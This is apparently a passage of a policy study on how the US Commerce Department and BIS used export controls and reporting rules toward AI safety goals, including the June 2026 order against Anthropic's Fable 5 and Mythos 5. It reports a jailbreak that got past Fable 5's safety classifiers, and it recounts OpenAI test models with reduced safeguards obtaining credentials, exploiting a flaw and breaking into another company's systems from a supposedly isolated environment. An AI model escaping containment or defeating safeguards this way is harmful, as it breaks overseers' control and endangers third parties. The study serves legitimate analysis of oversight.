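| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.6 million | Applies | Does not apply |
| 10,000 | 600 | 6% | 9.6 million | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 16 million | Does not apply | Applies |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 96 million | Applies | Applies |

#### Checks on customers and countries

Suppliers must ask data centers how they check their customers, including whether they check for indirect ownership or control by anyone from a restricted country. In a passage quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS also requires suppliers to consider whether those customers train models for a restricted company or provide models to one. A French developer could therefore create a licensing problem for its data center by supplying a model to a Chinese bank, but not by skipping safety tests.

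Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the restricted countries as Macau and 24 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, Haiti and Zimbabwe.

BIS added its separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The National Law Review (2026) explains that officials will consider how well each country controls its own exports and how far it cooperates with BIS.

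The exemption for buyers with an American parent company gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, which serves the promotion goal. But it does not let them rent freely to Chinese companies, because, as WilmerHale points out, the control on renting has no exception for data centers that American companies run. Suppliers must file monthly reports under the exemption, and from these BIS will learn where large numbers of chips are, who owns the buyer and how much computing power the chips provide.

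In the preamble to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS cites the danger that advanced AI could help foreign actors develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. People who work on AI safety worry about the same kinds of misuse. But the control on renting applies only when the computing power is provided to or for restricted companies, however carefully they train their models. The license requirement for the five countries also doesn't depend on how models are trained, but on where the chips are going and who owns the buyer.

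#### Legal authority and authorship

BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to technology through cloud services. BIS issued the rule without it and presented the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". Two days before the announcement, Bessent had said that the government already had all the powers it needed. Passing the bill would not have helped with the safety goal, because it concerned foreign adversaries and not careless developers in the United States or France.

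According to the announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. WilmerHale sees this wording as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The wording might have let Commerce tell exporters that the decision was not its own, or let Treasury claim credit while Commerce was under attack, but we do not know who insisted on it.

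### Bargaining or presidential control?

Krasner's view that the president decides the matters he follows fits the H200 sales and the ownership rule well. President Trump announced the sales himself, and BIS had a rule ready within six weeks. BIS suspended the ownership rule soon after his talks with Xi. If BIS's staff saw denial as their mission, Wilson and Halperin would predict some resistance, but the sources used here report none. The staff may have objected privately and lost, or they may be less attached to denial than outsiders assume. Either way, a president who wanted to make careless developers more careful could probably change BIS's rules within weeks, and could trade the new rules away just as quickly.

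The Megaspeed dispute looks more like bargaining, though not the simplest kind where each department defends its own institutional interests. The Trade Representative's office favored a listing that could have upset a trade truce, while the department responsible for keeping chips from China held back.

It is also unclear whether Commerce was defying the president. If he cared most about the truce, Commerce was carrying out his policy by delaying. But The Straits Times mentions press reports that Lutnick had stalled a crackdown on chip diversion that the president wanted. If those reports are right, a cabinet member obstructed the president for months on a matter the president was following, which is hard to explain on Krasner's view.

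The remote-access rule is better evidence for bargaining because BIS officially acknowledged that other officials had written it. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a strict rule, as the bargaining model would predict. But political pressure on Commerce was also growing, so we cannot separate its effect from that of the change in authorship. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes some of the changes as widely expected. The rule also runs to 132 pages, so officials probably began it well before the Megaspeed dispute became public, and the dispute may have affected only the timing.

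Selznick's idea that agencies come to serve the groups they depend on gets mixed support. Nvidia lobbied for the H200 sales and got them. The New York Times reported that the Megaspeed case moved from Commerce to Justice after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted officials. House Democrats are investigating Nvidia's influence. But Nvidia did not get permission to sell Blackwell chips, and the November rule restricts many of its customers. Nvidia also put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before Commerce listed the company, so the delay did not protect further sales from Nvidia to Megaspeed, although an earlier listing might have drawn unwelcome attention to past sales.

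News coverage makes the evidence about Megaspeed look stronger than it is. Several of the articles reprint Reuters reports, and much of the detail about private meetings comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios, the Financial Times or The New York Times. None of these sources reveals what the president told Lutnick in private. The committee's records could settle some of the dispute, since they should show when any department proposed listing Megaspeed, whether the members agreed to wait, and how each voted.

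## The attempts to cover domestic and allied training, 2023 to 2026

Most chip controls since 2022 have been meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies and other restricted parties. Under President Biden, BIS also tried twice to cover developers with no ties to those parties. It proposed requiring American companies to report their largest training runs, and it wrote a worldwide licensing rule that included allied countries. BIS never applied either rule to any developer.

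### Reports from American developers

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Secretary to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The examples in BIS's later draft rule included models that help non-experts make biological weapons and models that evade human control through deception. A model that evades human control could do harm even if no adversary obtained it, so the order covered at least part of the safety goal.

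Because export law does not cover domestic training, the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the president prepare American industry to supply the national defense. The Act allows the president to require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. An earlier order had delegated this power to Commerce, which had passed it on to BIS. BIS already used it to survey industries for the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies.

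On January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. On September 11, 2024, it published a proposed rule that would have added quarterly reports.

#### Who would have reported

A company would have had to notify BIS if it planned, within the next six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as an addition). It would also have had to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and linked its machines at more than 300 gigabits a second. BIS planned a separate survey, with a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

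An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so about 100,000 of them would reach the cluster threshold of 10²⁰. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or less than 12 days. Real training is slower, and at an assumed 40% of full speed the run would take 29 days. A company with 20,000 H100s would not have had to report its cluster, but at the same 40% it would have passed the training threshold after about 145 days and had to report the run.

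The 750 or so H100s that a Chinese company may rent without a license under the November 2026 rule would need more than ten years to do as much. BIS therefore set its later threshold for denial far below the scale of frontier training, while its reporting threshold was, by its own account, above "all or virtually all models in use". BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to report, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies reported, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or eight weeks of one person's work.

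BIS was supposed to update the thresholds as technology advanced, and it noted that this might limit the number of companies covered. That would keep the workload manageable, but if officials raised a threshold mainly to limit their workload, larger and larger training runs would go unreported.

#### What BIS would have asked, and why

After each notification, BIS would have asked the company about its training plans and how it protected training from sophisticated attackers. It would also have asked who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run it) and how the company guarded them. It would have requested the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or unwanted behavior, and asked what the company had done to improve those results. BIS was interested in tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons,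 find weaknesses in software, influence events or copy itself.

BIS justified the questions mainly by the needs of military suppliers, though an agency that cared only about preventing accidents would want much the same information. It argued, for example, that it needed to know how companies tested their models' reliability because manufacturers would build these models into military products, where a failure could kill someone. It also wanted to know whether the government should "stimulate development" of such models, which is closer to the promotion goal. In its announcement, BIS said the information would help ensure that the technology met strict standards for safety and reliability, and mentioned "furthering America's technological leadership".

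This may have a legal explanation. The Defense Production Act supports collecting information for national defense, so BIS's lawyers would have needed a defense purpose whatever the officials cared about. It could also be an early sign of goal displacement, with officials redefining safety as a service to the armed forces before the first quarterly report arrived, but the legal explanation is simpler.

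#### Collecting information without the power to stop a run

Suppose that a company decided in March to begin a large training run on May 1. It would have notified BIS by April 15. If BIS had sent its questions the same day, the company would have had until May 15 to answer, two weeks after the run began. BIS could have demanded a more complete answer within 14 days, or asked further questions and allowed seven days for a reply, but it could not have told the company to wait. The proposal set no standard for models to meet, so a company that promptly reported alarming test results would have complied and could have continued training.

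The reports could still have been useful. A president who learned of a serious danger could have looked for another legal power to deal with it, and a company might have tested more carefully if it expected officials to read the results. But the Defense Production Act keeps such reports confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense, so outside researchers could not have checked whether a company's tests were any good or whether BIS did anything with the results.

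#### Was BIS the right home?

BIS invited comments on the whole proposal, particularly on how often companies should report, how it should store the information and where to set the thresholds. It did not specifically ask whether another agency should receive the reports. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Merton's argument about rules also gives a reason to doubt that a threshold will identify the dangerous models.

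The main argument for BIS was that it already had the legal power and staff who were used to handling companies' secrets. The main argument against it was that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also part of Commerce, had people who knew more about testing AI models. The department could have had BIS collect the answers and the institute's evaluators assess them.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, three months after the comment period closed. BIS had not issued a final rule, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the proposal as not enacted. The revocation ended the duty to collect the reports but not the power to require them, which comes from the Defense Production Act. A later president could order a similar survey as long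 as Congress keeps that part of the Act in force.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule treated allies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its second attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule, officially titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, for some model weights. It divided the world into three groups, which Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes as 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones and everywhere else.

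| Group | Examples | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | United States, United Kingdom, Germany, Japan | Mostly unrestricted | Companies based there could generally receive them |
| Middle | Poland, Israel | Presumed approval up to the country's allocation, then presumed denial | Presumed denial |
| Embargoed | China | Effectively prohibited | Presumed denial |

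The diffusion framework considered where a company was headquartered as well as where the chips were going. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS would have presumed approval for a company based in a low-risk country even if it wanted to use the chips in another country, as long as that country was not in the embargoed group. A British company building a data center in Poland would therefore have had an advantage over a Polish one.

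Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains the allocations for the middle group. If Poland's allocation had been, say, 50,000 chips, officials would have presumed approval for applications until the total reached that number and presumed denial afterward. A careless Polish developer could have received its chips while a careful one was refused, because the careless one applied earlier.

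#### Conditions for data centers

A data-center company could avoid applying for each shipment by becoming a validated end-user. According to BIS's website, the company needed a credible plan for meeting standards on physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, or a record of meeting them. It also had to show that it would obey US export law and respect human rights, and it could not have ties to certain foreign military organizations.

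These security conditions were the closest the rule came to safety requirements. If a developer trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, strong security at the data center would make it harder for criminals to steal the weights. But it would not stop the developer from testing the model badly or releasing it to the public. The conditions applied to the company running the data center, which might have known little about how its customers trained their models.

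#### The control on model weights

The new category 4E091 controlled the weights of only the most advanced closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) attributes the exemption for open models to the government's view at the time of their risks and benefits. The exemption left an obvious gap in denial, since an adversary can download published weights. The gap was at least as serious for safety, because a developer cannot take back a dangerous model once people everywhere have copies.

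The control also included a foreign direct product rule, according to the National Law Review. Such a rule applies American law to certain things made abroad with American technology. Some model weights trained by a British company could therefore have come under US control, and the company might then have needed permission to send them to a customer in Poland, but it would not have needed permission to train the model.

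An American or British developer would have faced limits mainly on where it sent closed weights, while a Polish developer would also have had to compete for its country's allocation of chips. These limits would have applied no matter how carefully a developer trained its models.

#### The reasons in the preamble

FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces the opening of the preamble, which begins with the risks and benefits of advanced AI. Some of the risks are reasons to deny AI to particular users, such as foreign armies and repressive governments that could use it for mass surveillance. BIS also warned of risks beyond these users. It said AI could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, and cited the Department of Homeland Security's concern about attackers who do not work for any state. A terrorist could misuse a model from California,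 not only one from a Chinese company.

But BIS described these risks as the work of "malicious actors". It left out accidents and models that escape human control, though it had considered both in its reporting proposal four months earlier. It also expected large benefits from AI "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions", so it seemed to judge a model's safety largely by who had it and how well they guarded it. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* similarly summarizes the goal as keeping advanced models from malicious actors while giving "secure and responsible" foreign companies access. The rule therefore served the part of the safety goal that concerns theft and misuse, which overlaps with denial, but did little about careless development.

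### When the rule ended

News reports in May 2025 said the government had rescinded the rule, but lawyers reported its formal rescission in November 2026. The earlier reports probably referred to the decision not to enforce the rule, and the later ones to its legal removal.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The rule formally took effect |
| January 15, 2025 | The rule appeared in the Federal Register |
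| May 12 or 13, 2025 | BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and meanwhile not enforce it |
| May 15, 2025 | Companies would have had to start complying with most of the rule |
| January 15, 2026 | The remaining data-center conditions would have applied |
| November 19, 2026 | The formal rescission took effect |

Sources differ by a day on when BIS announced the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (Nikakhtar, 2025) gives May 12, and Mondaq gives May 13. WilmerHale dates the release of the replacement to November 15, 2026, and The Legal 500 dates it to November 16. The rescission took effect three or four days later.

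The rule stayed in the official regulations for the 18 months between the announcement and the formal rescission. The eCFR's online copy of *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* from August 7, 2026 still included the exception for allied countries. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still listed the data-center conditions later that month. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule removed the exception, the data-center conditions, and the control on model weights.

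BIS had contributed to the rule's failure by giving companies four months to prepare. It justified the delay by citing the Export Control Reform Act's passage on American technological leadership. The delay was a reasonable concession to the promotion goal, but it gave the next administration almost four months to cancel the rule before anyone had to comply.

### Did the agency fail, or did the president change?

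Both attempts might have failed under any president if BIS could not absorb a goal so different from its usual work. The sequence of BIS's work gives this view some support. BIS took more than ten months to turn the October 2023 order into a proposal, and did not complete the reporting rule in the four months that remained. In those four months it finished the Diffusion Rule, which fills 41 pages of the Federal Register, and put it into effect before receiving public comments. When time was short, BIS first finished the rule closer to the denial goal, as Wilson and Halperin would have expected.

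The order has other explanations, though. BIS had already obtained answers from the leading developers in its January 2024 survey, so it had less reason to hurry. The choice also may not have been the bureau's. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes the Diffusion Rule as the product of a broad process involving several agencies. And the quick survey shows that BIS could carry out at least the first step of a domestic safety duty with a routine it already had.

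The timing fits the other explanation, that a new president withdrew both attempts before anyone could test the agency. President Trump revoked the order before BIS had finished the reporting rule, and his appointees dropped the Diffusion Rule days before companies had to comply. BIS officials never had to decide what to do about a bad quarterly report, or whether to refuse chips to an allied developer under the allocations. Neither attempt therefore shows whether they would have neglected such work in favor of denial.

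The Diffusion Rule might have survived the change of president. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) cites news reports that Biden officials had consulted the incoming Trump team about the rule, and Gibson Dunn expected the concerns behind it to keep motivating Trump officials. Some AI companies supported the rule, but Nvidia, AMD and many foreign governments opposed it, and Microsoft's president told the Senate that it made the United States look like an unreliable supplier to 120 countries. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, Commerce justified the reversal by saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". The reversal therefore reflected the promotion goal as well as the change of president.

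The Trump administration later drafted its own rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, but Commerce withdrew it in March 2026, according to Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*. Approval would have depended partly on agreements between governments and on how much computing power a buyer wanted. An official called the draft preliminary, and Commerce said it would not return to the "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous" Diffusion Rule. This suggests that officials under either president could design controls that covered allies, and that the obstacle was getting political leaders to adopt and keep them.

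The change of president therefore better explains why the two attempts ended, though it does not show that BIS would have pursued safety well if they had continued. Both were also easy to cancel because they depended on decisions by the president and his appointees. Congress had not required the reports or the worldwide licenses, so the new administration could end them without congressional approval.

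## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Trump administration sent the American developer Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models. The order lasted 18 days. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes it as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

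### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that might help with a cyberattack.

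Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Bessent, and that the administration then told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of how much warning Anthropic had on Friday, June 12. An official said the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull its latest model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained "national security threat". The letter arrived at about 5:20 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. A source familiar with the company told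 Fortune that the government had never before suggested that Fable was a security threat.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the letter, which required a license before Anthropic provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, but not citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Americans therefore lost access even though the order had no legal power over their use of the models, much as old export limits on encryption had weakened software in the United States.

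Senior political appointees led the government's side. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names Bessent, Lutnick and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among the main participants. Under Secretary Kessler of BIS joined parts of the discussions.

### How the order ended

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what standard he had applied, whether other models could do the same things, and what Anthropic had to do to regain access to the market (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

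On June 26 Lutnick sent another letter, which removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under control, so Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared about who was using a model as well as what it could do, because they knew who the Mythos partners were.

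Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often.

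Commerce ended the dispute by withdrawing its requirement instead of granting a license. Defense, State and Energy therefore did not have to decide, through the usual committees, whether an American developer's safeguards were good enough.

The promotion goal probably helped keep the order short-lived. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could weaken confidence in the American AI industry. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that, the day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a model that anyone could download. They call the timing no coincidence, but Z.ai must have built the model long before. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he mentioned strengthening "America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment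 of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. A BIS rule permits an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military-intelligence agencies of certain countries, including China and Russia. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

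Lutnick wrote that there was a risk of the models being diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right, because he stated the conclusion that the rule requires but not the facts behind it.

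Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the order some factual basis. But the firm knows of no earlier case of the government using these grounds to require licenses for all foreign persons worldwide. A risk from Chinese intelligence does not obviously justify shutting out Canadian users, for example.

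The emerging-technology provision may support a broader control, but the four members of Congress read the statute as requiring consultation among departments and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology for control. They asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Even if Commerce could control the models, it still had to show that letting a foreigner use one counts as exporting it. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and the user receives only a reply, not the model's weights.

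The strongest argument against Commerce comes from BIS's own past advice. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also explained in 2016 that someone "releases" technology only by revealing it, and that a theoretical chance of access is not enough. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

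Commerce's strongest argument is that a model's replies can contain controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein notes that those items can include tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 sent working attack code to a user abroad, controlled information would have crossed the border even if the weights never left the country.

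But most replies contain nothing of the kind. On this theory, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic could not reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The legal case would depend on how well the classifiers worked, which was also the main question for safety. Lutnick did not make this argument in his letter, which controlled the models themselves. Mayer Brown points out that the letter identified no controlled items that the models would help someone develop, produce or use.

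Commerce could also argue that access gradually gives away the model. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* compares this to reverse engineering object code, which the rules do not treat as a release of the source code. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering, and Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories have extracted its models' abilities this way.

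The government's case was strongest for controlling the weights, since an employee who works with them directly has access to the technology itself. But that control would apply only to Anthropic's foreign staff, including people the company might need to fix the jailbreak. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such bans lock most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born staff are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

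According to Rozenshtein, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. The bill weakens Commerce's legal case here, as it does for the November rule, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to settle a doubt. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the practical case for acting despite the legal doubt: if officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

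#### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked the court to vacate the order. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada, and the company called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential". TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers and that no existing export classification covered access to a hosted model.

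The Export Control Reform Act shields most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, so an argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers had better prospects than an argument that it had misjudged the jailbreak. But Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Once Legion could use Fable 5 again, it had little reason to seek an urgent injunction. If Commerce can withdraw an order this quickly, courts may seldom have time to decide whether such orders are lawful.

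### Three explanations for the order

#### A safety concern and a borrowed tool

The government may have been trying to prevent cyberattacks and used export law because it had no better legal tool. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an administration official who said that Commerce acted because of the jailbreak, after Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. An executive order of June 2 had set up only voluntary testing of advanced models before release, deliberately avoiding licensing.

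The sequence of events on June 12 supports this explanation. According to the Anthropic source, officials first told the company to take the models down altogether, and turned to foreign users only after this failed. The focus on nationality may therefore have come from the legal tool rather than the original concern.

Anthropic, however, was not obviously careless. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the company, outside groups and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Anthropic also reported that every model it tested, including one of its own small models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If so, the shutdown prevented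 very little.

This comparison comes only from Anthropic and covers only what Amazon's report showed. A jailbreak that exposes minor flaws today might lead to something worse. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave a much graver account, saying the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. The public evidence does not show which account is closer to the truth.

#### Keeping the models from adversaries

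The legal grounds and Lutnick's mention of "diversion risks" in his second letter both point to a denial concern. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person in reporting that the government suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. But according to Fortune (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access with the company, which already forbids use of its products from within China.

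The legal grounds are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Commerce had to refer to foreign military intelligence to use that rule, much as BIS had needed a defense purpose for its reporting proposal. Officials with a general safety concern could have given much the same grounds in both cases.

The order was also poorly suited to denying adversaries technology. It shut out British and Japanese users along with Chinese ones, although BIS usually distinguishes carefully between allies and adversaries. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, doubted that it denied China much, because China had announced its own programs that could find software flaws about as well as Mythos. Those announcements may be exaggerated, as may an American company's claims about its newest model.

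#### A quarrel with one company

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration before the June order. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon was right to expel the company. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

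However, Hegseth's pleasure does not show that he or the quarrel caused the order. Amazon, an Anthropic investor, raised the alarm. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that later in June the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, whereas Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model that was already on sale. That difference could explain why only Anthropic received an order.

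In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman mentions another claim, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. If true, this would fit both a concern about denying foreign access and a dispute over who was in charge.

The table compares the main facts with the three explanations.

| Fact | Safety concern | Denial concern | Political conflict |
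|---|---|---|---|
| Officials first demanded that Anthropic take both models down for everyone | Fits well | Fits, if any public release could reach an adversary | Fits |
| Lutnick cited military intelligence in China and Russia | Fits, because the rule required it | Fits well | Little bearing |
| The order covered citizens of allied countries | Fits | Broader than necessary | Little bearing |
| Models with similar abilities reportedly stayed available | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits well |
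| OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Approved users got Mythos 5 back first | Fits | Fits well | Little bearing |
| Commerce lifted the controls after a new classifier and new promises | Fits well | Fits | Fits, if the aim was to make the company yield |

A security concern about the jailbreak probably prompted the order, since that best explains its timing and the terms on which it ended. The quarrel may have made officials less patient with Anthropic and the company less willing to trust them. The order's legal language came from the goal of denial, which may also have been part of the motive. Preventing cyberattacks is part of both the safety and denial goals, so officials may not have chosen between them.

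The case gives limited support to the prediction, drawn from Wilson and Halperin, that officials would justify safety cases by pointing to an adversary. Officials did so here, but they had little choice under the law.

### Released models and models in training

The June order restricted who could use two finished models. It set no standard for how Anthropic trained them and did not stop the company from training a more capable successor. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees a broader policy shift from controlling weights and hardware to controlling who may use a model and for what.

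The solution also dealt with how the model is used. Anthropic trained a new classifier, placed between users and Fable 5, and did not report changing the underlying model. It promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before broad release. By that stage, a company has finished most of the training, and its own staff may have used the model for weeks.

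This matters because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe an example from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in a computer environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained login credentials, found an unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment and reject press reports that the models had "gone rogue". They argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release and too little to how companies run their models.

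Requiring licenses for foreign users would not have made OpenAI's test environment more secure. Commerce could in theory have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from the models, but that might have removed some of the people who could fix the problem. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the breach but mention no export order in response. Because their article is about export controls on AI models, the omission is some evidence that Commerce issued none.

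In the following months, the companies themselves restrained training. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training. These pauses went further toward the safety goal than the June order, which did not restrict training, but each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume.

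### Capacity, standards and consistency

Commerce showed in June that it could stop the use of a model within hours, but it is less clear that it could judge whether a shutdown was warranted. The four members of Congress asked who had carried out the technical evaluations behind the order, and the letter had given Anthropic no details. The department's own evaluators, at CAISI, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's specialists thought well of the safeguards that had led to the shutdown.

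Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that the government can already assess models but has no published standard for acting on the results. Under one standard he describes, officials could restrict a model only if it gives an adversary abilities not already available elsewhere. Under the other, they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defense relied on the narrower standard. The broader one would let officials act before an ability spreads and cannot be taken back, but it could cover nearly every advanced model.

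Hoefer expects agencies to drift toward the broader standard because it is easier to apply. An official needs only one good test to establish that a model can write attack code, but would have to know what every rival model can do to establish that the ability is new. The workplace inspectors Wilson described made a similar choice when they concentrated on violations that were easy to see.

Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but officials cannot say whether that is enough until they decide how many attempts to assume and how much harm a success could do. If the classifier failed in exactly 1% of cases and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would get through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The risk could still be low, because Anthropic monitors users and says that the replies that get through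 are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

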